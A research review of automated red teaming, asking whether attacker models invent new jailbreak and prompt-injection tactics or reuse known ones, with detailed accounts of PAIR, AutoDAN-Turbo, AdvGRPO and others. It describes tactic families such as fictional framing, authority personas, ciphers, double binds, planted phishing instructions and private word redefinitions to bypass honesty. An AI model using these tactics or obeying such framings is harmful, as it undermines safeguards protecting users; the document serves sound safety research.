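# Whether automated attackers invent new ways to manipulate language models

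## What an automated attacker does and what would count as a new tactic

Automated red teaming uses one language model to test another by trying to make it misbehave. It grew out of manual testing, in which people wrote provocative messages, read the answers and recorded the failures. Manual testing is slow and expensive and exposes testers to a lot of unpleasant text, so since about 2022 researchers have used models to do much of the writing. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual setup as having three parts: an attacker, which writes the messages; a target, the model being tested; and a judge, a program or model that decides whether the target's reply counts as a failure.

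Automated attackers often succeed, but a high success rate doesn't show whether they invent new means of influence or produce new versions of the fiction, role play and false authority that people were already using. The difference matters to developers because they train their models on known attacks. An attacker that only rewords those attacks will mostly test whether the training still works when the wording changes.

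### The attack loop

A run begins with a goal, usually a single sentence, such as getting the target to draft a phishing email. The attacker receives the goal with some instructions and writes a message, and the target replies. The judge then scores the exchange, often only as a success or failure. After a failure, the attacker receives its message, the reply and the score, and writes a new message. This repeats until an attempt succeeds or the run reaches its limit on attempts.

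Recent systems keep this basic structure. *CART* (2026) calls the attacker a challenger and runs the same loop against plain models, which return text, and against agents, which are models that operate software tools and leave a record of their actions. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) changes who explains a failure. The target criticizes the failed attempt in its own session, and a separate attacker uses that criticism to write the next attempt without seeing the target's full context.

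The simplest automated attackers write messages from a single prompt and never read the replies. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built one in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to test a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list until they had half a million distinct questions. They then put the questions to the chatbot, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

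A second kind of attacker is adaptive, meaning that it changes its next attempt based on the target's earlier replies. The standard early example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, ran in 30 parallel streams of up to three attempts each. It found a successful message for 88% of 100 goals against Vicuna, a small open model, for 48% against GPT-4 and for none against Claude 2.1. Developers have since replaced all of these targets, but the experiment is still relevant to whether attackers invent tactics. Most successes came on the first or second attempt, so refinement contributed less than the name suggests, and in very long runs the attacker ended up repeating itself. Chao and colleagues had also supplied the approaches, in three sets of instructions built on logical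 appeal, authority endorsement and role play. Role play alone produced 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. When they removed the worked examples from the instructions, the share of goals reached fell from 93% to 76%, and the remaining attacks seemed to them blunter and less creative, though they call this observation anecdotal. A fair part of PAIR's variety therefore seems to have come from its seeds, the human-written examples and descriptions that an attacker receives at the start.

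Reinforcement learning gives a third kind. Here the judge's score serves as a reward, and training adjusts the attacker's weights so that messages of the successful sort become more likely. Perez and colleagues tried this as well. Because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on one message that works, they added a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with, and minimised

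$$\alpha \cdot \text{KL} + (1-\alpha) \cdot L_{\text{RL}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and KL measures how far the attacker's next-word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the attacker drew offensive replies on more than 40% of attempts, about eleven times the rate of the attacker that had only a prompt. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", being variants of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With $\alpha = 0.4$ its questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers. This loss of variety during training, called narrowing below, was visible in the very first experiments.

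Newer trained attackers accept any goal stated in plain language. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter attacker of this kind, using a judge that applies a rubric generated for each goal and a reward with three possible values. Training and adaptation are separate properties. An attacker may have learned from a million replies during training and still write its message during a test without reading any.

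Attackers also differ in what they revise as they search, and *AutoRISE* (2026) classifies them on this basis. Some, like PAIR, rewrite the message, while others add to a written collection of strategies. AutoRISE has a coding agent rewrite the program that produces the attacks.

The loop relies on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, although it agreed only 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real successes, because it called only 7% of harmless replies successes. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attack can also fool the model judging it. A study of novelty can therefore leave out a new tactic because the judge missed its successes, or include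 one that only fooled the judge.

### What the attack is for

An attacker may want forbidden content. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. "Direct" means that the attacker prompts the model as its user.

An automated attacker may instead try to make the target follow planted instructions, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls a web page or document that the target will read while working for somebody else. In one test case from *AutoPI* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and text planted on the article's page is meant to make the agent send the colleague a phishing link. Success is easier to establish than with forbidden content, because a program can check whether the agent sent the link. AutoPI still uses a model as a judge, but only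 to work out why an attempt failed.

The attacker may instead want the target to abandon a value or position it has stated. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) asks a model multiple-choice questions and then insists over several turns that a wrong option is correct, either using one of six persuasion techniques or just repeating the claim. If this works, the target gives up a correct answer but produces no forbidden content.

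Most experiments test whether an attacker can get a model to produce forbidden content or follow planted instructions. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* points out that the same loop works for both, since the only difference is whether the attacker's text arrives in a user's message or inside an outside resource. Getting a model to give up a position has received less attention, and findings about tactics may not carry over to it. For example, a fictional frame gives a model a pretext for writing something it would otherwise refuse, but it is less clear how one would help an attacker change the model's mind.

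### New in what respect, and compared with what

A message can be new at three levels. It may make an old appeal in new words. It may use a new tactic, meaning a different way of influencing the target, as when the sender stops giving reasons and cites an expert instead. Or the tactic may belong to a new family, meaning a group of tactics that work in the same general way.

The borders between these levels depend on who drew up the list. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew on decades of social science to sort 40 persuasion techniques, which roughly correspond to tactics, into 13 broader strategies, which roughly correspond to families. Their credibility-based family includes both expert endorsement, which cites specialists, and authority endorsement, which cites trusted sources such as major newspapers. Under a coarser list with one entry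 for appeals to authority, switching from citing a professor to citing a newspaper would be only a change of wording. A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), uses the same 40 techniques but splits one of them, "exploiting weakness", into belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation. An attacker that moved from one of these three to another would be changing tactics under the 2026 list but not under the 2024 one.

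Whether a tactic counts as new also depends on the reference set, the known tactics it is compared with. At least four reference sets are in use, and they lead to different conclusions.

The easiest comparison to check is with the attacker's own seeds. *ATTCK-R* (2026) marks each tactic in its attackers' final collections as "Initial" if it was among the seeds and "New" otherwise. Two of the eight most frequent tactics, Progressive Context Anchoring and Incremental Context Framing, were new. They appeared in 67% and 50% of 24 pairings of attacker and target. Their names are similar, and anchoring and framing are both in Zeng and colleagues' list. Names are weak evidence either way, but "New" here means only that the tactic was not among the seeds.

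Novelty can also be measured against a wider reference set, the attacks that humans have already documented. In an early comparison of this kind, Perez and colleagues took the 100 noun phrases in their attacker's questions that most often led to offensive replies and found that 35 never occurred in a collection of attacks by paid human testers. This shows new wording, or at most new topics. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures novelty against its seeds, patterns in public benchmarks and known attack families combined. The documented record keeps growing, so a claim of novelty needs to specify a date and the record used. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one attack as "independently novel" at the time of discovery but reports that concurrent work had also found it, so two teams may well have arrived at it separately.

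Users of deployed chatbots employ more tactics than researchers have written down. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took 16,854 adversarial prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations, had GPT-4 label the tactics in each, and merged labels with similar definitions, which left 5,688 distinct clusters of tactics. The same procedure found 162 clusters in 400 messages written by PAIR. The users' sample was about forty times larger, so the totals exaggerate the difference in variety, and the counts would change with the threshold for merging. Still, some of the users' tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful text, were missing from earlier systematic accounts. WildTeaming calls these tactics novel, which they were relative to the literature, though users had been using them for some time.

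Finally, a tactic can be new relative to the target's own training data. Developers probably care about this most, since the target has had no direct preparation for a tactic missing from that data. Outsiders can seldom check whether a tactic is missing because, as WildTeaming notes, the developers of frontier models keep their safety-training data closed even when they release the weights. A tactic's success doesn't show that it is new to the target, since targets also fail against tactics they have trained on.

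### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model to write a note telling a friend that the friend's poem is excellent. The model has judged the poem weak, and it replies that it is committed to honesty and will not say what it believes is false. The user has already made one appeal, saying that a professor of ethics sees no harm in kind falsehoods. The user might send any of three messages next.

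In one, the professor becomes a leading moral philosopher and every sentence changes, but only the wording is new. The tactic is still expert endorsement, which belongs to the credibility family on Zeng and colleagues' list.

In another, the user cites the professor and adds that the friend will read the poem aloud in ten minutes, so the note must go out at once. Both tactics are old, though expert endorsement belongs to the credibility family and time pressure to the scarcity family. It is an open question whether combining them counts as a new tactic if nobody has recorded the combination before.

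WildTeaming would count a combination of known tactics as new. Its method samples several tactics from the mined collection, asks a model to apply them together, and presents the results as novel jailbreaks. This view has some merit, because a target model that resists each tactic separately may comply when two are combined, and a developer who had trained against them one at a time would want to know that.

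If every new combination of known techniques counts as a new attack, a program could produce new attacks for a very long time by drawing techniques at random, since forty techniques yield 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Other researchers distinguish combining known techniques from discovering new ones. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) criticizes earlier adaptive attackers for finding either a narrow range of attacks or only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. It aims to search combinations of documented tactics systematically, and treats this as a separate task from discovering undocumented ones. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, likewise list combining skills and discovering skills as separate operations.

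Researchers could narrow the dispute by sending the two appeals separately and then together. If the joint message succeeds about as often as one would expect from trying each in turn, it is only two old tactics used together. If it succeeds where neither appeal does alone, a list of single tactics would not have predicted the result, and there is some reason to call the combination new, though it would not be a new family of tactics.

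In the remaining message, the user proposes that "excellent" will mean "unfinished" for the rest of the conversation. The model could then write "excellent" without lying under the agreed definition, while the friend would read the word in its ordinary sense. None of the 40 techniques describes this. Framing is the closest, and NIST's catalogue has an entry for swapped words, but there the swap makes a sensitive request harder for the target's safety training to catch, whereas here it gives the target an excuse to comply. The tactic is new relative to these lists, and perhaps its family is too, but it is centuries old in documented human practice, since early modern casuists argued at length over whether a speaker who privately means something else by his words has lied. An attacker that came up with it unprompted would have done something more interesting than paraphrasing, but any claim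 that the tactic is new would still need to specify what it was compared with.

### Four ways of measuring novelty

The cheapest measure is distance between text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. *AgenticRed* (2026) defines the novelty of a successful message $x$ as its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours among earlier successes:

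$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_j).$$

This needs no list and no human labeller, and it catches an attacker that sends the same text over and over. But the distance lumps together topic, wording and tactic. Replacing the poem with a cake could easily move the numbers further than adding the ten-minute deadline. WildTeaming's results show how far apart text and tactics can drift. In its test against Vicuna, the average similarity among successful attacks was 0.527 for WildTeaming and 0.530 for PAIR, which is no difference to speak of, yet WildTeaming's attacks contained 55 clusters of tactics and PAIR's 27. AutoDAN, a method that mutates human-written jailbreaks, scored 0.969, so its attacks were close to copies of one another, and they contained 36 clusters, more than PAIR's. (The cluster count itself relies on embeddings, though of the tactics' definitions and not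 of the whole messages, so it is no independent yardstick.)

Labels from a fixed list identify tactics more directly, and a reader can check them, but they miss any tactic that isn't on the list. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-4o a persuasive text and a list of strategies and asks for exactly one name, with "Other" and "No Strategy" as the alternatives. The message about the professor and the deadline would get only one label, which would leave out half its content. A careful labeller would put the private redefinition of "excellent" under "Other", while a less careful one would choose the nearest familiar strategy. Even the "Other" label doesn't distinguish a real invention from a muddled message.

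Coverage measures how much of a predefined list an attacker reaches. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for example, reports how many of six threat categories a run has activated. Coverage is good at exposing narrowing, because an attacker that uses only role play will score badly on a list of tactics. But an attacker can score perfectly without inventing anything, and a tactic outside the list adds nothing to the score. Rawat and colleagues see the same limit in methods that steer an attacker through a grid of attack styles and harm categories, because these methods reach only the styles and categories they are given.

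Transfer means taking messages that worked on one model and trying them on others. Of the messages PAIR found against GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini, but 2% or fewer on Llama 2 and the two Claude models. A high transfer rate makes it unlikely that the attacker has merely found a quirk of one model, but it is poor evidence of novelty because old tactics transfer too. Chao and colleagues also tried ten of the most popular templates from a public website of human-written jailbreaks, and these worked for an average of 56% of goals on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on Gemini. A low transfer rate does not count against novelty either, since a new tactic may happen to work on only one model.

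Some systems add several such measures together. AutoRISE guides its search with a single score that combines attack success rate, diversity, novelty and coverage. This is a sensible way to rank candidates, but an increase in any of the four measures can raise the score, so it can rise even when the attacker has found no new tactic.

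## Attackers that build their own strategy lists

PAIR starts over with each goal, so it can't reuse what worked on earlier ones. Later attackers keep a written list of what has worked and consult it. These lists make novelty easier to study because each entry has a name and a definition that readers can compare with tactics people had already documented.

AutoDAN-Turbo is an early attacker that builds its own strategy list, and later papers still use it as a baseline. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) claimed that it finds strategies "from scratch, without any human intervention or predefined scopes". The models it targeted, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, are now outdated, but researchers have made much the same claim for newer attackers. The AutoDAN-Turbo experiments let us examine that claim fairly closely.

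### How AutoDAN-Turbo fills its library

The system has a summariser in addition to the usual attacker, target and judge (here called a scorer). In the main experiments, one model, either Gemma 7B or Llama 3 70B, served as both attacker and summariser.

The run begins with an empty library and 50 harmful requests. The attack loop runs on each request, and the attacker can use any method. The scorer grades each reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 10 (a complete and usable harmful answer). The loop stops when a reply scores above 8.5 or after 150 attempts. A log records every message, reply and score.

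The program then picks two attempts at the same request at random from the log. If one scored higher, the summariser reads both exchanges and explains what made the stronger message work better. It gives the difference a name and a one-sentence definition, which the program stores with the stronger message as an example. The summariser also receives the library's existing entries, so that it can return one of them instead of writing a duplicate. In the example of the weak poem, a bare request for a flattering note might score 2 and a version citing the professor of ethics might score 5. The summariser would probably name the difference something like "expert endorsement".

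Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any added text that leads to a higher score. This definition is loose because two attempts drawn at random differ in many ways, and the summariser has to pick one difference as the explanation. The procedure never removes that element and tries the message again. Each entry is therefore a guess about why one message did better than another, although later attempts make some use of it.

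The program files each strategy under the reply that the weaker message received. When the target later turns down a new request, the program looks up the stored replies most similar to that refusal and picks the strategies that gained the most points after them, since what overcame one sort of refusal may overcome a similar one. If the best of these strategies gained more than 5 points, the attacker must use it. If the gains were between 2 and 5 points, the attacker may combine several strategies. If even the best gained less than 2, the attacker must avoid them all and think of something else. Once the library has filled up, the attacker is therefore mostly directed to find a new approach when the old ones have failed.

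After the first 50 requests, Liu and colleagues ran five passes over the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. They then stopped updating the strategy library and ran a final pass over the same requests. The attack succeeded on an average of 56% of requests across eight target models with Gemma as the attacker, and 58% with Llama 3. The best competing method averaged 33%, and PAIR averaged 23%. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the Gemma version succeeded on 84% of requests and the Llama 3 version on 88.5%. Against Claude 2.1, the Gemma version succeeded on 1.6%, slightly less than the 2.0% for requests sent with no attack.

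With the library, a successful attack also took only 6.7 queries on average, compared with 52.6 for PAIR, and success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets. These benefits are good reasons to keep a library, but a library of old tactics could provide them just as well.

### What the entries look like

The library grew to 73 strategies with Gemma as the attacker and 56 with Llama 3. The strategy that Liu and colleagues chose for the first page of their paper combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Both are among the 40 persuasion techniques listed by Zeng and colleagues, as "expert endorsement" and "non-expert testimonial", so the strategy is one of the 780 possible pairs of techniques from that list.

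The resemblance is probably not a coincidence. The summariser's instructions include 40 persuasion terms, apparently the same list, and encourage using them as ready-made names. The attacker's instructions are to "come up with unique persuasion methods". Nobody gave the attacker a message to copy on its first attempts, but people did suggest that it try persuasion and supplied terms for describing what it found.

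Some of the entries Liu and colleagues print fall outside those 40 terms. One is the double bind, which offers the target two options that both mean complying. Another hides a command inside a longer passage, and is described in its definition as a technique from conversational hypnosis. A third implies a backstory in which compliance is normal. These are new relative to the 40 terms, but people used double binds and hypnotic suggestion on each other long before language models existed.

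The names can also mislead. One strategy is defined as vividly describing a future in which the desired thing has already happened, but in its stored example the attacker instead pretends that the target explained the subject a week earlier. Counting tactics by name would put this entry in the wrong family.

Liu and colleagues checked the summariser's labels against human judgement. Five outside evaluators each read 20 attack messages and chose the best label from the summariser's own, three similar ones and "Other". Agreement with Gemma was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people can tell the labels apart and match them to messages. The test was small, though, and it didn't measure how many of the 73 entries are separate tactics, or how many someone had already described.

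### Adding seven human strategies

A more revealing experiment added seven strategies from published papers to the library. In one condition it added them at the start, when the library was empty, and in another after the system had run for 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy. The table shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, with the number of strategies in the library in brackets.

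| Attacker | Target | Nothing added | Added at the start | Added after the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 36.6% (73) | 38.4% (82) | 40.8% (86) |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8% (73) | 74.4% (81) | 81.9% (85) |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B | 34.3% (56) | 36.3% (63) | 39.4% (69) |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% (56) | 90.2% (63) | 93.4% (70) |

The table's baseline for Gemma against GPT-4 Turbo is 73.8%, but the figure for the same pairing in Liu and colleagues' main results is 83.8%. One of the two is presumably a misprint. If 83.8% is correct, the human strategies lowered the success rate for that pairing.

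In the other three pairings, adding the human strategies early raised success by about 2 percentage points, or roughly eight requests out of 400, which could easily be noise. Adding them late raised it by 4 to 5 points. The library also grew more with the late additions. Adding seven strategies at the start left it seven to nine entries larger, so the human strategies account for nearly all of that growth. Adding them after the stall left it 12 to 14 entries larger. Assuming all seven went in, the system had found another five to seven that it hadn't found in the previous 3,000 iterations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a full library offering more strategies to combine with the new ones, which seems plausible.

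The attacker had therefore stopped finding new strategies while its library still lacked techniques from the literature. Several of the seven disguise the text of a request rather than persuade, for example with ciphers, pictures made of typed characters or a mixture of languages. An attacker asked for persuasion methods may well never produce a cipher. If that is why the search stalled, a different prompt might have restarted it as well as the seven papers did. Liu and colleagues don't report a control for this, such as adding seven strategies that a model had written under other instructions, so it's unclear whether the added strategies had to come from people.

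Another of their experiments suggests that the limit lies in the attacker more than in the target. They built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B as the attacker, then let the system go on learning against seven targets. With Llama 2 7B still attacking, the library stayed at 21 strategies against every one of them. With six other attackers it grew to between 23 and 35. New targets gave the old attacker no new ideas, while new attackers brought some of their own. (The summariser may have changed along with the attacker, in which case some of the growth could come from a different model's habits in naming things.)

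### Later systems

In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also describe their attacker as finding strategies from scratch, but they train it by reinforcement learning. One model writes a strategy without seeing any particular goal, and another applies that strategy to a goal. Training changes only the first model. Since each strategy has to serve many goals, the reward should favour general approaches over tricks that work once. Successes against a well-defended target are rare, so the researchers also test each message on a deliberately weakened copy of the target. The attacker earns 1 point if only the copy gives a harmful reply and 2 if the real target does too. A penalty discourages it from repeating earlier strategies.

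For Auto-RT, people supplied the goals, the judge, the penalty and the harmful text used to weaken the copy. On goals not used in training, its hundred best strategies succeeded in 56% of attempts against Vicuna 7B, compared with 32% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Against Llama 2 7B, the figures were 13.5% and 0.5%.

The researchers measure diversity mainly by how little the attacker's own strategies resemble each other, which can't show whether people already knew them. In a better test, they defended the target against the first batch of strategies and attacked again. Auto-RT's success rate against Vicuna 7B fell only from 56% to 47%, while the rate for an attacker that had learned to imitate successful strategies fell from 37% to 5%. So Auto-RT could still find strategies that the new defence didn't cover. That is useful to a developer, but people may already have known those strategies.

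Wen and colleagues gave JailbreakSkill 16 starting skills distilled from earlier jailbreak papers. Each skill is a written procedure for rewriting a request. Six change the surface of the text, three turn the request into code or a form to complete, and seven put it in a different setting, such as a story or a historical question. The system tries these skills on every goal, groups the failures by type of harm, and looks for a common cause. It then writes a new skill by refining an old one, combining several or "discovering" one.

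In this scheme, a discovery is a procedure for a kind of failure that the current library doesn't cover, so novelty is judged against that library. The example that Wen and colleagues call novel presents a request as a document that the target has to finish. The starting library already contained code completion and table filling, in which the target completes something in much the same way. The example looks like a new tactic in an existing family, and it might not count as new at all on a coarser list.

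The system keeps a candidate skill if it solves at least one goal that had defeated the others. This is a lenient test of usefulness, since a skill tried on many unsolved goals may succeed once by luck. The new skills raised the average share of goals reached by 17.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 13.4 on another. Against GPT-5.4, the gain on the first benchmark was 48.6 points. A goal counts as reached if any attempt at it succeeds, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts. In *ATTCK-R*, some experiments produced tactics missing from the starting set, but the number of new ones soon levelled off over repeated runs.

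Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, studied an attacker that keeps no list, so a person has to read its messages to find out what it learned. They used reinforcement learning to train it to get instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs from a target model. Training began against a version of the target that rarely refused and moved to a stricter version each time the attacker did well, until it faced the original model. People supplied the attacker's instructions, a description of each behaviour, the judge and the data for weakening the target.

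When each behaviour had its own attacker, this method beat both alternatives in all twelve combinations of behaviour and target. Its average success rate per attempt ranged from under 1% to 61%. Attackers trained directly on the original target succeeded in only one of the twelve.

Burzyński and colleagues then inspected successful messages against one target, Google's Gemma 4 31B with reasoning on. Attackers trained separately, from different random seeds and for different substances, had arrived at similar strategies. They often gave the target an authoritative role, such as a scientist, professor or tutor, and presented the request as teaching or coursework. In one run that the researchers tracked, the messages moved from openly hostile scenarios towards academic ones. The researchers note that the expert and educational roles resemble known persona strategies, in which the user asks a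 model to take on another identity. They present the training method as new, rather than the strategies, although the paper's title includes the word "discovering".

### Recall or invention

Whether these attackers work without human templates depends on what counts as a template. AutoDAN-Turbo's first attempts had no attack message to copy, but its summariser's instructions included a human list of 40 strategy terms. Any attacker built on a pretrained language model has also learned from human text, which almost certainly includes descriptions of jailbreaks.

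If an attacker produces a tactic that no person gave it, we still don't know whether it invented the tactic or learned it from its training text. People were posting role-play jailbreaks on Reddit in 2022, well before Llama 3 existed, so that model's training text could include them. Burzyński and colleagues' attacker is a Qwen model from 2026, so its training text could include AutoDAN-Turbo's published strategies and much of the research that followed. Even if the model didn't memorise a particular attack, its training text presumably also covers salesmanship, negotiation and confidence tricks, and it may be applying those techniques to a new target.

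Whether an attacker invents tactics or reuses ones people have written about may not matter much to a developer fixing a model, because any tactic that works reveals a weakness to fix. But it does matter for predicting what these attackers will do next. An attacker that only reuses tactics can be faster and more thorough than people, but it can't get far ahead of what they have already written, while one that invents tactics might find weaknesses nobody has thought of.

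Several experiments could help show whether an attacker invented a strategy or selected one it could already produce. The easiest is to have the attacker write many messages with no target and no scores, label the tactics in them, and check which entries in its strategy library appear. If an entry appears, the attack loop only had to select it. If it never appears, it is more likely to be an invention, although a different prompt might have brought it out.

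Researchers could also use an old open model as the attacker and count how many of the tactics it finds were first published after its training text ends. The model can't have copied those tactics from the publications, but its training text might contain the same ideas in another setting. Searching that text, where it is public, would help. Finding no match would still be weak evidence that an idea is absent, because the text could describe it in different words.

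The most convincing experiment would train two attackers that differ only in whether their training text includes writing about jailbreaks. If both found the same tactics, those tactics couldn't have depended on published attacks. This would be expensive, and the filtered model would still know a lot about how people manipulate one another. Researchers would also need to check the tactics against a broad record of human attacks, such as the tactics WildTeaming collected from users' conversations.

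None of these five papers appears to have run such a test, but AutoDAN-Turbo comes closest to providing evidence, though unintentionally. While the library is still empty, the attacker's instructions, as printed in the paper, contain the request but none of the target's replies. The earliest entries therefore probably come from what the model could already write, and the scores are only used to select the better attempts. The library that stayed at 21 strategies until the attacker was changed also fits this explanation. If the attacker were learning new tactics from the targets' replies, at least one of the seven targets would probably have led to a new entry.

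The similar strategies that Burzyński and colleagues found are harder to interpret. Their attackers all started from the same pretrained model, so they may have settled on professors and coursework because that model's training data included descriptions of persona attacks. But the attackers whose messages the researchers compared also faced the same target, and they may have settled on these themes because that target was most likely to answer academic requests. Repeating the training with a different attacker model against the same target would help distinguish these explanations, though two models trained on much of the same internet text could still develop similar strategies because of that text.

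## Microsoft's experiments with attackers rewarded only for success

Burzyński and colleagues read successful messages after training and noticed how similar their attackers' strategies were. Three studies from Microsoft measure variety numerically, and two track it across training updates. The attackers succeeded more often as training went on, but their messages became more alike, and many ended up relying on fiction.

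### AdvGRPO and the remedies that failed

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a method for training attackers by reinforcement learning. The attackers are open Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They start by sending single messages to GPT-4.1, which is not trained. Some then move on to conversations, in which the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message. Others move on to self-play against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which the researchers alternate between training the attacker and training the target every ten steps. Self-play works less well if the attacker starts untrained, because the target easily refuses its weak attempts and learns little from them.

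The attacker earns several rewards. For the main one, GPT-4.1 grades the target's reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the goal ($a$), harmfulness ($c$) and detail ($d$), and the reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

The reward for the target's reply ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the reply has nothing to do with the goal. Another reward, with half the weight, is for the attacker's message, which should stick to the goal, follow the strategy in its instructions and read fluently. Attackers that reason before they write can also earn a reward for reasoning that is concise and doesn't turn into a refusal to attack. The method puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them, so that none dominates. None of the rewards is for variety, and rewarding attackers for following the instructed strategy may even discourage it.

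Training made the attackers much more successful. With one message per goal, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 23% of held-out goals to 79%. With up to five messages, it rose from 59% to 90%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a version of the same model that no longer refused requests but hadn't been trained as an attacker. With one message, it succeeded on 22.5% of goals, about the same as the ordinary model. So training must have taught the attacker something about which messages work, not just made it more willing to attack.

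However, the messages also became repetitive. When the researchers sampled several attacks on the same goal, the trained attacker nearly always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over the possible next words. One adds a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens of a message, where the attacker commits to an approach. The other, called OPEFO (on-policy entropy-flow optimization), rescales each training update to keep entropy roughly level. The researchers trained three attackers that differed only in the remedy and had each write eight messages per goal. The bonus raised the average embedding distance between messages for the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but it lowered the success rate from 84% to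 73%. OPEFO changed neither figure noticeably. The bonus was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.10 to 0.15 made the attacker's messages incoherent.

With the bonus, the attacker added documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work to its pretexts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this as surface variation, because every message still puts the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A finer list of tactics might count some of these pretexts as distinct, since a novel and a staff training course give the target different reasons to comply, but people had already documented both pretexts.

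This comparison has no untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety the training removed. It also covers only single messages to a fixed target, although Bullwinkel and colleagues think self-play has the same problem.

### How GRPO turns success into a training signal

AdvGRPO is built on an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each goal, the attacker writes a group of messages, and the algorithm compares each message's reward with the rewards of the rest of the group:

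$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of message $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The update makes the words in a message more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

AdvGRPO combines advantages from several rewards. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Chris Tava, 2026) uses only one reward, which is 1 if the judge records a success and 0 if it doesn't.

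Suppose an attacker writes 16 messages asking for the flattering note about the weak poem. One of them presents the note as a line in a short story, and the target writes it. The other 15 messages fail. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0625 \times 0.9375}$, or about 0.242. The successful message therefore has an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx +3.9,$$

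and each failed message has an advantage of

$$\frac{0 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx -0.26.$$

The one success has as much weight in the update as the 15 failures combined. Every word in the successful message gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the message's story, opening words and length, whether or not each contributed to the success. A lucky success also gets as much weight as one the attacker could repeat.

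The weights change as the attacker improves. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When half the messages succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. When 15 of the 16 succeed, each success gets +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.9. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

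Under this scheme, the attacker can drop a tactic that still works. Suppose half its messages use the short story and succeed 30% of the time, while the other half cite the professor of ethics and succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 25% and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the story messages have an average advantage of roughly +0.12 and the professor messages roughly −0.12. The update makes the story messages more common and the professor messages rarer. After enough updates, the attacker might use the story almost every time.

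A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one Perez and colleagues used, works against this. Tava gives the penalty a small weight of 0.005 and doesn't test other weights.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava's attacker was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had also used, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The attacker's instructions contained the goal and a statement that this was an authorised safety evaluation, but no strategies or examples. Twice in each round, the attacker wrote 16 messages for each of 96 goals and then received an update. The target then trained on some of the successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, so each attacker received 24 updates.

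After every update, the attacker also wrote eight messages for each of 26 other goals. Tava used these to calculate Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), which compares the variety of the trained attacker's messages with that of the untrained attacker's:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

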